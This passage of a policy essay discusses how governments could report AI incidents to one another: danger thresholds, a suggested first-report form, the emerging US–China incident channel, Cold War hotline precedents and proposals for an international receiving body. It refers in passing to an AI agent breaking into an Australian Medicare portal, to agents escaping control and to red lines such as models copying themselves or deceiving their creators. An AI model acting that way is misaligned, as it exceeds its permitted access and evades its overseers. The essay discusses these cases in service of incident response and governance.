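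The drawback is that companies write these levels themselves, and they can raise a threshold or test less thoroughly. A company with no published levels would never have anything to report. The levels also differ between companies, so an ability that counts as critical at OpenAI might not appear in another company's levels at all. Lee and Hedlin describe a Chinese scheme, from the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia, that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can safely publish a green model in full, must release a yellow one in stages or with restricted access, and must hold back a red one for review. China could use a red rating as its trigger for reporting, but the scheme is about releasing models, so it may not help with models used only inside a company.

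An AI safety institute's finding would be more independent, because the institute could run the same tests on several companies' models and would have no product to sell. But Lee and Hedlin report that the main US federal testing body has an annual budget of only $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models last year, while British developers released one. At least for now, a rule that relied only on institutes would miss most of the dangerous models, especially in China, which has no central institute.

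It would therefore make sense to require a notification when a model reaches a company's top danger level or an institute makes its finding, whichever comes first. The rule should also apply when a company cannot rule out that a model has reached that level. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule this out for Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). A threshold based on that statement would have given other governments 25 more days of warning than one based on the final rating. OpenAI made both statements publicly, so a notification would mainly have added practical advice, but for a secret internal model it could be the only warning other governments receive.

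This threshold would eventually produce too many reports as well. OpenAI's later models may also reach Critical, and competitors' models will probably follow. Once every leading model can break into well-defended systems, another report of this ability would be of little use. Governments could report the first model to reach a level, and after that only changes that require new precautions, such as a developer publishing the weights of such a model or thieves stealing them.

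### What a first report should contain

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a common format for describing AI incidents but no rule about when to send a description to another government. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria, which the OECD chose from 88 candidates after studying incident databases, product recalls and its own system for classifying AI. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, though the framework itself is non-binding. It is meant to help policymakers compare incidents and identify risky systems.

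A common format would let an analyst in Brazil compare a Japanese report with a Canadian one. But an official trying to stop an AI agent that is still running shouldn't have to complete 29 entries first. The first report should be short enough to write in an hour, and the sender should leave an entry blank if the answer would take a day to find.

The table contains a suggested form for a report. The right-hand column is an invented notice, written as if the US government had warned Australia about the Medicare break-in in mid-August.

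| Field | What the sender writes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The event in two or three sentences | An AI agent ran commands on the Medicare statistics portal without a password. It read and wrote files. |
| When | The dates of the event and its discovery | 18 June; discovered by 12 August |
| Systems at risk | Affected systems, and others with the same weakness | The portal, and any site running the same software |
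| Containment | Whether the AI system is still active and the flaw still open | Agent stopped. Flaw still open. |
| Protective steps | What the recipient should do now | Take the portal offline. Keep its logs. Search for files written on 18 June. |
| What is uncertain | Suspicions, gaps and the time of the next update | Credentials may have been taken. Update in 24 hours. |
| Contact | A technical specialist who is available at all hours | Name, telephone number and secure address |

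The entry on uncertainty would have been useful in the real case, where OpenAI had to correct its first account of whether the agent had accessed credentials. If the form had included a space for what the company didn't yet know, Australian officials might have changed the passwords without waiting for the correction.

A capability warning needs slightly different answers. Under "systems at risk", the sender would name a type of product, such as the software that controls hospital scanners. Under "containment", it would say who can use the model and whether the model's weights are secure. Under "protective steps", it might advise hospitals to keep backups offline and install updates within a day. If the sender can't suggest any precaution, it should probably tell only a few governments until it can.

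The first report should ask everyone involved to preserve their logs, even if nobody has time to read them yet, because investigators will need much more information later. An AI agent's behaviour unfolds over many steps, so a single input and output won't explain it. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected the views of 23 experts on security incidents involving agents, list the agent's permissions, memory, tools and messages to other agents among the useful records. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short for an intrusion that develops slowly.

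The experts also warned that reports can leak and that attackers may target the reporting system itself. A sender can limit the damage by leaving out anything the recipient doesn't need for its own protection. In a first report, a government could normally withhold:

- the exact commands or code the AI system used;
- the model's weights, design and training methods;
- the location of the developer's computers and the gaps in its security;
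- the questions used in a capability test;
- the names of employees, whistleblowers and intelligence sources;
- for a biological danger, the name of the pathogen and any steps for making it.

The home government should not withhold that the event happened, which systems are at risk, whether the AI system is still active, or what the recipient can do in response. Sometimes an affected state will need a detail that the home government would otherwise withhold. If an agent may have hidden a program on a hospital's server, for instance, the hospital's engineers may need part of the code to find it. The home government could give that code to the engineers and leave it out of the notice to other countries.

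## Direct warning lines between governments

A government that wants to warn another about an AI incident needs someone to contact and a reason to expect an answer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up direct lines for nuclear emergencies during the Cold War, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create one for AI incidents. By 5 December neither government had announced that the AI channel was working.

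### The US–China channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the American proposal public on 20 September. American and Chinese economic officials, meeting in New York before President Xi Jinping's state visit, discussed giving early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but those talks led to no regular meetings.

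The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September. It said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day but called the technology AI, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) shows.

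President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term for "the applicable emerging technologies" (reprinted as Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The change of name is harmless if "super intelligence" just means AI. But neither statement lists the technologies it covers, so an official who didn't want to report an accident with an ordinary chatbot could argue that it wasn't super intelligent.

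The statements also differed slightly on timing. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The obvious occasion was the Asia-Pacific summit that China was hosting in Shenzhen.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. The warning channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

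A few days later Reuters reported that the emergency mechanism, which Bessent had discussed with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in September, was not yet operational. According to VOA (2026), which relayed the report, the two governments had communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials. A warning could therefore already reach Beijing, but only if a senior American official knew about the incident and chose to call.

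Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Officials were due to discuss the channel's details that day, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed on a separate issue, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

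According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". None of these accounts mentions progress on the incident channel.

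The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend (Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026)). The summit's main topics include new technologies, energy security and simpler regulation, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026). Trump and Xi will also have trade to discuss, because their countries' truce expires on 10 January 2027.

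### What remains undefined

The public statements leave at least five questions open:

- Which incidents require a message? Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that this was unclear in September, and it was still unclear in mid-November.
- Who will answer? Neither government has named an office or said whether anyone will be on duty at night. Bessent and He have other jobs.
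- How quickly must a government send a warning, and how soon must the other reply?
- What happens after an alert? The recipient might have a right to ask questions, see logs or get help removing an AI agent, or it might have no rights at all.
- How will companies' information reach the channel, given the gaps in both countries' reporting rules?

The last question could matter most. Suppose a developer notices 80 per cent of serious incidents and tells its government about half of those. The government warns the other country about half of the incidents it hears of, and 80 per cent of its warnings reach someone who can act. With these invented numbers, the other country receives a useful warning in 16 per cent of serious incidents (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). A perfect line would raise that share to only 20 per cent. If the developer instead told its government about 90 per cent of the incidents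 it noticed, the share would rise to almost 29 per cent, even with the imperfect line.

Lee and Hedlin similarly call the channel a small step in the right direction. They want the White House to publish its framework for testing advanced models and make it binding, or to work with Congress on a law. They also want an industry body or a government agency to choose and pay the companies' auditors. They suggest that in China, the Cyberspace Administration could define how companies report while technical institutes develop and check the tests. They expect it will take a long time to reach binding agreements that each country can verify.

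### Hopes and doubts

Supporters of the channel mainly hope it will prevent misunderstandings. The full title of *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Officials who had exchanged routine messages for a year would find it easier to judge an alarming one.

Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, said the September summit's emphasis on crisis management and working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stable relations more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Those relations now depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The two countries will still need an AI channel after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

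The main reason for doubt is that both governments are still competing to build the most powerful AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said attackers were using them. American officials who share his view may not believe a message from China saying that an intrusion was an accident.

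But the United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile when they set up their first direct line. They needed it because they distrusted each other and each could destroy the other by mistake.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line on 20 June 1963, and it opened 71 days later, on 30 August. By 5 December 2026, the same number of days had passed since the White House announced the AI channel, though the comparison is a little unfair because the 1963 negotiators had settled the equipment and the route before they signed.

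The hotline connected teleprinters, machines that send and print typed messages, rather than the red telephones usually shown in films. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Each government wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to choose their words and reduced the risk of a hasty translation. Operators tested the line every hour.

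Written messages would also suit AI incidents. An engineer searching a hospital network for an escaped AI agent may need file names and network addresses, which are easy to get wrong over the phone.

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders might have thought the Americans were joining the war, so President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

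An AI channel would have to do much the same after an accident. Johnson didn't have to prove anything or reveal much, but he had to send the message before the aircraft's movements alarmed anyone. A working line doesn't guarantee calm, since two days later Kosygin used the same one to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting.

The hotline agreement did not list any events that either leader had to report. That worked for a war, which leaders could hardly overlook, but it would work less well for an AI incident that only a few engineers know about.

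### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. The two sides would send urgent messages mainly over the hotline.

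A second duty applied when a country's missile-warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, again only if this could create a risk of nuclear war. A third required advance notice of planned missile launches that would extend beyond a country's territory toward the other country.

An AI agreement would need a duty like the first one for an escaped agent, because the home government would have to try to stop the system as well as report it. But the condition about nuclear war leaves a lot to the judgement of the government sending the warning, as does Bessent's phrase about incidents that could threaten national security.

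On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack after data from a training exercise got into them. Officers checked other sensors and found the mistake within minutes. American officials apparently did not notify the Soviet government. The story soon reached the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter about the danger of such errors. Once officials know that an alarm is false, they can easily persuade themselves that it never created a risk, and an AI company that has just shut down an escaped agent could reason the same way.

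In October 1986, an explosion and fire crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Ronald Reagan about it the next day, whereas the Soviet Union had said nothing for almost three days after Chernobyl earlier that year. The 1971 agreement may have helped, but Soviet leaders also had little chance of hiding a burning submarine so close to the United States.

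### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging messages too routine for a president. Both centers opened the following spring, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff work around the clock.

The centres mostly handle notices about missile launches and arms-control treaties. Under a 1988 agreement, each country announces launches of its long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date and the launch and impact areas. Every such launch must be reported, so officials don't have to decide whether a particular one might frighten the other side. Under the New START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged about 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023.

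If they arrive every week, these routine messages also show a centre's staff that the equipment works and help them recognise the people at the other end. If an AI channel carried only reports of disasters, years might pass between messages, and the next one could reach someone who had never seen one.

Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the centres' work to cyberattacks in 2013. In October 2016, after hackers had released thousands of stolen emails, Obama's administration used this channel to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia denied responsibility. A line intended for explaining accidents is much less useful when the other government is acting deliberately.

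The centres have kept working even when relations have been very bad. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the notices the treaty required, but it said it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it warned the United States about 30 minutes before firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning helped prevent Americans from mistaking the launch for a nuclear attack. Ukraine had to depend on whatever the United States chose to pass on.

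### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The American experience with China is less encouraging. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority, although the two countries had agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents.

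The American and Chinese defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008, but it didn't ensure that calls were answered. Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans had tried the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

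China has also withdrawn from regular military talks to show displeasure. It cancelled several in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Senior officers resumed contact only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

Americans often attribute the unanswered calls to Chinese officers, who may need political approval before they speak. Some Chinese analysts give a more strategic reason. They argue that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver to speed. On that view, China refuses to answer so that these operations stay dangerous for American forces.

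This reasoning applies less clearly to AI. If an American AI agent enters a Chinese power company's network by accident, Chinese officials will probably want to hear about it quickly, since their electricity supply is at risk. They might be slower to report a Chinese accident, particularly during a dispute over Taiwan.

Both governments seem to recognise that military communication is unreliable. ABC News reports that in September 2026 they agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them. In 2015, Obama and Xi also agreed to create a hotline for urgent cybercrime cases and to hold regular ministerial talks, but the talks lapsed within a few years.

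### What two governments can do alone

A direct line is probably the fastest way to tell a rival about an accident. A government can send the details to the only other country it thinks is in danger, without having to persuade a committee. Officials are also more willing to admit a mistake privately to one foreign government than to the whole world. Two governments can reach an agreement much sooner than a hundred can.

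The US–China channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case, because Australia is not a party to it. Suppose an American agent breaks into a Chinese hospital through a flaw in software that hospitals in Vietnam also use. The United States could warn China within an hour and still leave Vietnam exposed. Both governments might prefer to keep the incident quiet, the United States because its company caused the break-in and China because its hospital was badly protected. If the warning went from China to the United States instead, American secrecy rules would also discourage officials from passing it on.

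Kosygin's message to Nasser shows that the recipient of a warning can warn others, but Kosygin had an ally to protect. A country without powerful allies would be less likely to receive a warning.

More direct lines would help, but the number needed grows quickly. If five countries had companies capable of causing serious AI incidents, and each wanted a line to every other UN member, they would need 950 lines. Most would sit unused for years, and many small countries couldn't keep a specialist on duty to answer them.

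A direct line also doesn't show whether a message is true. Before the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, regularly carried private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedy administration. He assured the Americans that Soviet weapons in Cuba were defensive. American spy planes then photographed nuclear missile sites there.

A government that receives a report of a break-in can check it against its own logs, but it can't do the same with a warning about what a model can do. If the United States told China that an unreleased model could disable power stations, Chinese officials couldn't test the model and might suspect an attempt to intimidate them. Bessent's plan to share testing methods would help them interpret an American test result, but they would still have to trust that the Americans had reported it honestly.

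The hardest test for the AI channel would be a breakdown in relations. Its early discussions took place within trade talks between economic policy officials, which has probably made progress easier because those officials meet often. But if the channel remains part of the trade talks, a new tariff dispute could interrupt it, just as Pelosi's visit interrupted the military talks.

The record of the nuclear centres suggests that the channel should have permanent staff and some routine messages that are sent even when relations are poor. The United States and China could begin with a daily test message and a monthly notice of minor incidents, sent even when there were none. If one side stopped sending them, the other would learn before an emergency that the line had failed.

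## Proposals for an international body to receive reports

If all 193 UN members reported AI incidents to one office, each would need only one communication channel instead of a separate one with every other government. Scientists, executives and officials have proposed versions of this idea since 2024, but no such office exists. Most of the proposals also omit the details that would determine whether a worried government would use the office.

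### What a receiving body could add

A receiving body could warn countries that the home government would forget or prefer not to warn. In the earlier example of a software flaw shared by Chinese and Vietnamese hospitals, the body could ask every member whether its hospitals ran the same software, so Vietnam could learn of the flaw on the same day as China.

The body's staff could also remove secrets from a report before passing it on. The home government would send one full report, and the staff would turn it into a page that named the software and explained how to protect it. They could leave out the sender's name, but this would do little to hide the source, because few countries have companies that build the most advanced models.

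An office that received everyone's reports could also compare them. Suppose developers in California, Paris and Hangzhou each lose control of an agent for an hour, and all three use the same free program to seal off their test networks. Each government might blame a careless engineer. The office, having read all three reports, would suspect the program and could warn its other users. The April 2026 framework for escalating incidents adds up the harm from incidents with a common cause, which requires someone to see all of them.

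A receiving body could also verify some reports, but not all. After a break-in, its staff could compare the home government's account with the victim's logs. To check a capability warning, they would have to test the model or watch someone else test it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable and comprehensive, and that the UK AI Security Institute has said its own tests can't certify a system as safe. The body could therefore confirm that its staff had watched a model take over a copy of some hospital software, but not that another model was harmless.

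### What a leak costs

In the earlier model of a government's choice, confidential reporting reduces the harm of telling from 100 to 40. Foreign help is still worth 10, and exposure after hiding still does 150 in total harm. Telling is therefore the better choice once the chance of exposure exceeds 0.2, instead of 0.6.

Now let L be the chance that a confidential report leaks, and suppose that a leak raises the harm from telling to 100 again. The average harm is then 40 + 60L, and the break-even chance of exposure is

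(40 + 60L − 10) / 150 = 0.2 + 0.4L.

With an even chance of a leak, the average harm is 70 and the break-even point is 0.4. If a leak is certain, the break-even point is 0.6, and reporting to the body is no better for the government than disclosing the incident publicly. A government that put the chance of exposure at 30 per cent would report to a body that never leaked, but not to one that leaked half the time. Reporting therefore depends partly on whether governments can trust the body, and one bad leak could lead many members to stop reporting.

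The break-even point also rises with the number of governments that receive the full report. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking it, the break-even point is 0.22 with one recipient and 0.36 with ten. With fifty it is 0.57, because at least one of them will almost certainly leak the report. A body that copied every full report to all its members would lose nearly all the benefit of confidentiality.

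Short warnings would avoid most of this loss. If a leaked warning raised the harm from 40 to only 50, the break-even point would be about 0.26 even with fifty recipients. A treaty could also help by making it more shameful to hide an incident. If breaking a treaty raised the added penalty for hiding an incident from 50 to 100, the break-even point with an even chance of a leak would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a body should worry more about who gets the full report than about how many countries get a warning.

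### Who would report what, and to whom

Chinese and Western scientists made an early proposal at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice in September 2024. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield.

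IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked each state to develop an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure states registered models, disclosed information and agreed on "tripwires", signs of danger that call for action. Experts and the authorities would set up incident reporting.

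The Venice group also wanted "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Gardels writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the red lines include systems that can copy themselves without human help, deceive their creators or help someone build weapons of mass destruction, so the proposal comes close to covering capability warnings. But developers would make their case to their own country's authority, and it is unclear whether that authority would have to tell anyone abroad about a worrying result.

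On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities.

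Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a notification system for AI incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went further and suggested requiring companies to share full "traces", the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces would help engineers elsewhere learn from an attack like the one on his company. But they can contain commands that a first report should normally withhold, so a receiving body would probably have to delay sharing them until the victims had fixed the flaw.

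UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent and credible oversight, Arab News reports. Such a framework could include a body to receive incident reports, but he apparently left that to the negotiators.

Some researchers would give the job to existing organisations. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, considers how to prepare for an AI crisis. Its recommendations include procedures for cross-border AI incidents at the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. These organisations could write the procedures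 without waiting for a treaty.

The same recommendations favour placing rapid-response teams in the international network of AI safety institutes. These institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading companies, so their staff would understand a technical report. Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes much more power, under a treaty that includes the United States and China. The institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and governments would have to pause development if an institute found an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to report harm caused by AI, and citizens could also report it. These reports would mainly serve to build public support for safety measures, and Scholefield and colleagues don't explain how a warning would reach an affected state.

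*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed and most ambitious proposal. It is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit some leading models of 2025 had already passed. An "Information Consolidation division" would receive governments' declarations, intelligence from their spy agencies and tips from individuals. Its main task would be to detect violations, but governments would also have to report banned discoveries their researchers made by accident.

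The table compares the proposals. A dash means that the published version or account gives no real detail.

| Proposal | Who reports, and what | Recipient | Secrecy | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement (IDAIS) | National authorities: incidents and information about models | A body that brings these authorities together | — | Set standards; penalties such as loss of market access |
| Bengio | AI incidents, under a common definition | A shared mechanism | — | — |
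| Altman | Governments, infrastructure operators and experts: incidents, vulnerabilities and threats | One another | Secure channels | — |
| Guterres | — | A framework open to all countries | — | Independent oversight |
| Chatham House | Governments and companies: cross-border incidents | Existing bodies and the network of institutes | Trusted channels, initially among allies | Coordinate the response; send experts |
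| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Companies and citizens: harm from AI | — | — | Audits; governments must pause dangerous development |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Governments, spy agencies and individuals: training runs, computer chips and suspected violations | The Information Consolidation division | Confidential, with an anonymous option; the US and China see everything | Inspections; orders to pause training |

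These designs deal mainly with how a body would receive information. They are much vaguer about whom it must then tell, which would have been the most important question for Services Australia. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China are sure to receive everything, because they would start as the only members of the governing council. The council could share sensitive information with other countries it invited to its discussions. A receiving body would need a rule, like the one in the nuclear notification convention, that any state at risk must get a warning even if the powerful members don't want to send it.

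### How a body could keep secrets

Rival governments already trust an international organisation, the IAEA, with sensitive information. It monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and over 1,400 of its cameras send back encrypted data, according to Scher and colleagues. Its standard safeguards agreement requires it to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. Its staff have a duty of confidentiality and can face criminal penalties for leaks.

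These rules help the agency obtain information that governments would otherwise withhold. Governments have given it satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. After receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium in North Korea, it demanded a special inspection there. Governments would need to trust a body that receives AI incident reports in the same way, because intelligence agencies may be the first to learn of an incident in another country.

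The IAEA's record on leaks is mixed. Its confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours of going out to member governments. In November 2012, hackers posted contact details for nuclear experts taken from one of its old servers. Somebody also leaked its confidential compilation of ruthenium readings in 2017. Governments have kept cooperating despite these leaks, so a body that receives AI incident reports doesn't need a perfect record. But the reports on Iran probably leak mostly through member governments, which is another reason to give governments warnings rather than full files.

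Intelligence agencies usually control leaks through the "third-party rule", under which nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting such practices to protect secrets found during inspections. This rule would be dangerous in a warning system if it covered everything. For example, the United States could report a flaw in hospital software and then refuse to let the body tell Vietnam about it.

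A better rule would split each report in two, much as the nuclear convention does. The body would always pass on what other countries need to protect themselves, and the home government would decide who saw the rest.

The body should also avoid holding some secrets at all. A collection of unrepaired software flaws from around the world would be a very attractive target for spies, and even the National Security Agency failed to protect its EternalBlue exploit. Staff could delete the technical details of each flaw once the software's owner had repaired it. They could read the most sensitive logs at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions. Scher and colleagues propose similar limits for information about training runs, with supervised access, a record of who has seen what and a ban on removing storage devices.

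Their plan gives reports much less protection from the United States and China, because the technical body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered. If an American laboratory reported that it had lost control of a system, Chinese officials would get the complete file, including any weaknesses in the laboratory's security. In the earlier model, a government that feared sabotage never gained by reporting, so it would probably break the treaty and stay silent.

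But Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the clause, because neither power would want to depend on a body that could hide things from it, especially about a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. A treaty that restricts what countries build may need this much openness between its two strongest members, but a system that only passes on warnings can work with less, because the recipient mainly needs to know how to protect itself.

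### American and Chinese objections

The United States has repeatedly opposed international control of AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council in September, he said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

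The United States has objected even to the UN's new annual discussions on AI governance, which have no power over anyone. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes American opposition a day before the discussions were launched in September 2025. Governments held them in Geneva in July 2026 anyway, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

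American officials seem to distinguish governing AI from warning people about it. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, although the administration opposed frameworks run by international bodies (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). He said the United States was still talking with allies about responding to certain security threats. Two days after Kratsios spoke at the Security Council, the White House announced its incident channel with China.

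A body that could only receive, check and forward reports would therefore have a better chance of American support than one that could also set standards or stop training. Kratsios's worry is reasonable about the more ambitious proposals. A cautious inspector could hold up a useful medical model for months, and companies might report less to an office that could punish them. The Venice group's market penalties and the pauses in the two draft treaties may be good ideas, but negotiators could put them in a separate agreement so that a dispute over regulation wouldn't stop countries from sharing warnings.

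Under this compromise, nobody could force a government to report. The United States might also decline to join even a weak body, as its departure from the World Health Organization suggests. It may prefer direct lines because they let it choose whom it tells.

China's complaint is different. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The network of AI safety institutes looks a lot like such a group, since it began in November 2024 with ten members and without China. Chatham House thinks cross-border response teams would be easiest to start among allies that already share intelligence, such as the G7 or the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Those teams could start work quickly, but Chinese officials would have good reason to fear that a report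 about a Chinese accident would reach the National Security Agency.

A body led by China would have the opposite problem. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters, but American companies are unlikely to send it their incident logs. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. That rules out many ways of confirming a capability warning, but it doesn't rule out sending a short notice that a test has gone badly.

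The two camps could start separately. The institutes could share full reports among themselves and send short warnings to a UN office, while China sent its own warnings to the same office. The UN staff would see less than a single global body would, and neither camp could easily check the other's claims. But a short warning may be enough to tell a Vietnamese hospital which machine to unplug. The Venice meeting suggests that specialists from both countries can agree on a great deal when they speak only for themselves.

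### Slowness and the nuclear comparison

Wilkinson and colleagues complain that the UN's search for consensus tends to produce the least demanding text that everybody can accept. In Chatham House's view, open discussions among many governments are also likely to be too slow to help in an emergency. This is a strong argument against letting a committee vote on each warning, but a weaker one against having a duty officer forward a notice under rules that governments have already agreed, as the IAEA's emergency centre does for nuclear accidents.

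Delay is hardest to avoid when setting up the body. According to a study of past disasters in The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and international politics, governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and more than three to agree on a pandemic treaty after COVID-19. Even the Mine Ban Treaty, negotiated through an unusually fast procedure, took 14 months. Guterres has asked for a broader AI framework within 12 months, which looks optimistic. An existing organisation could write a reporting form and appoint a duty officer much sooner.

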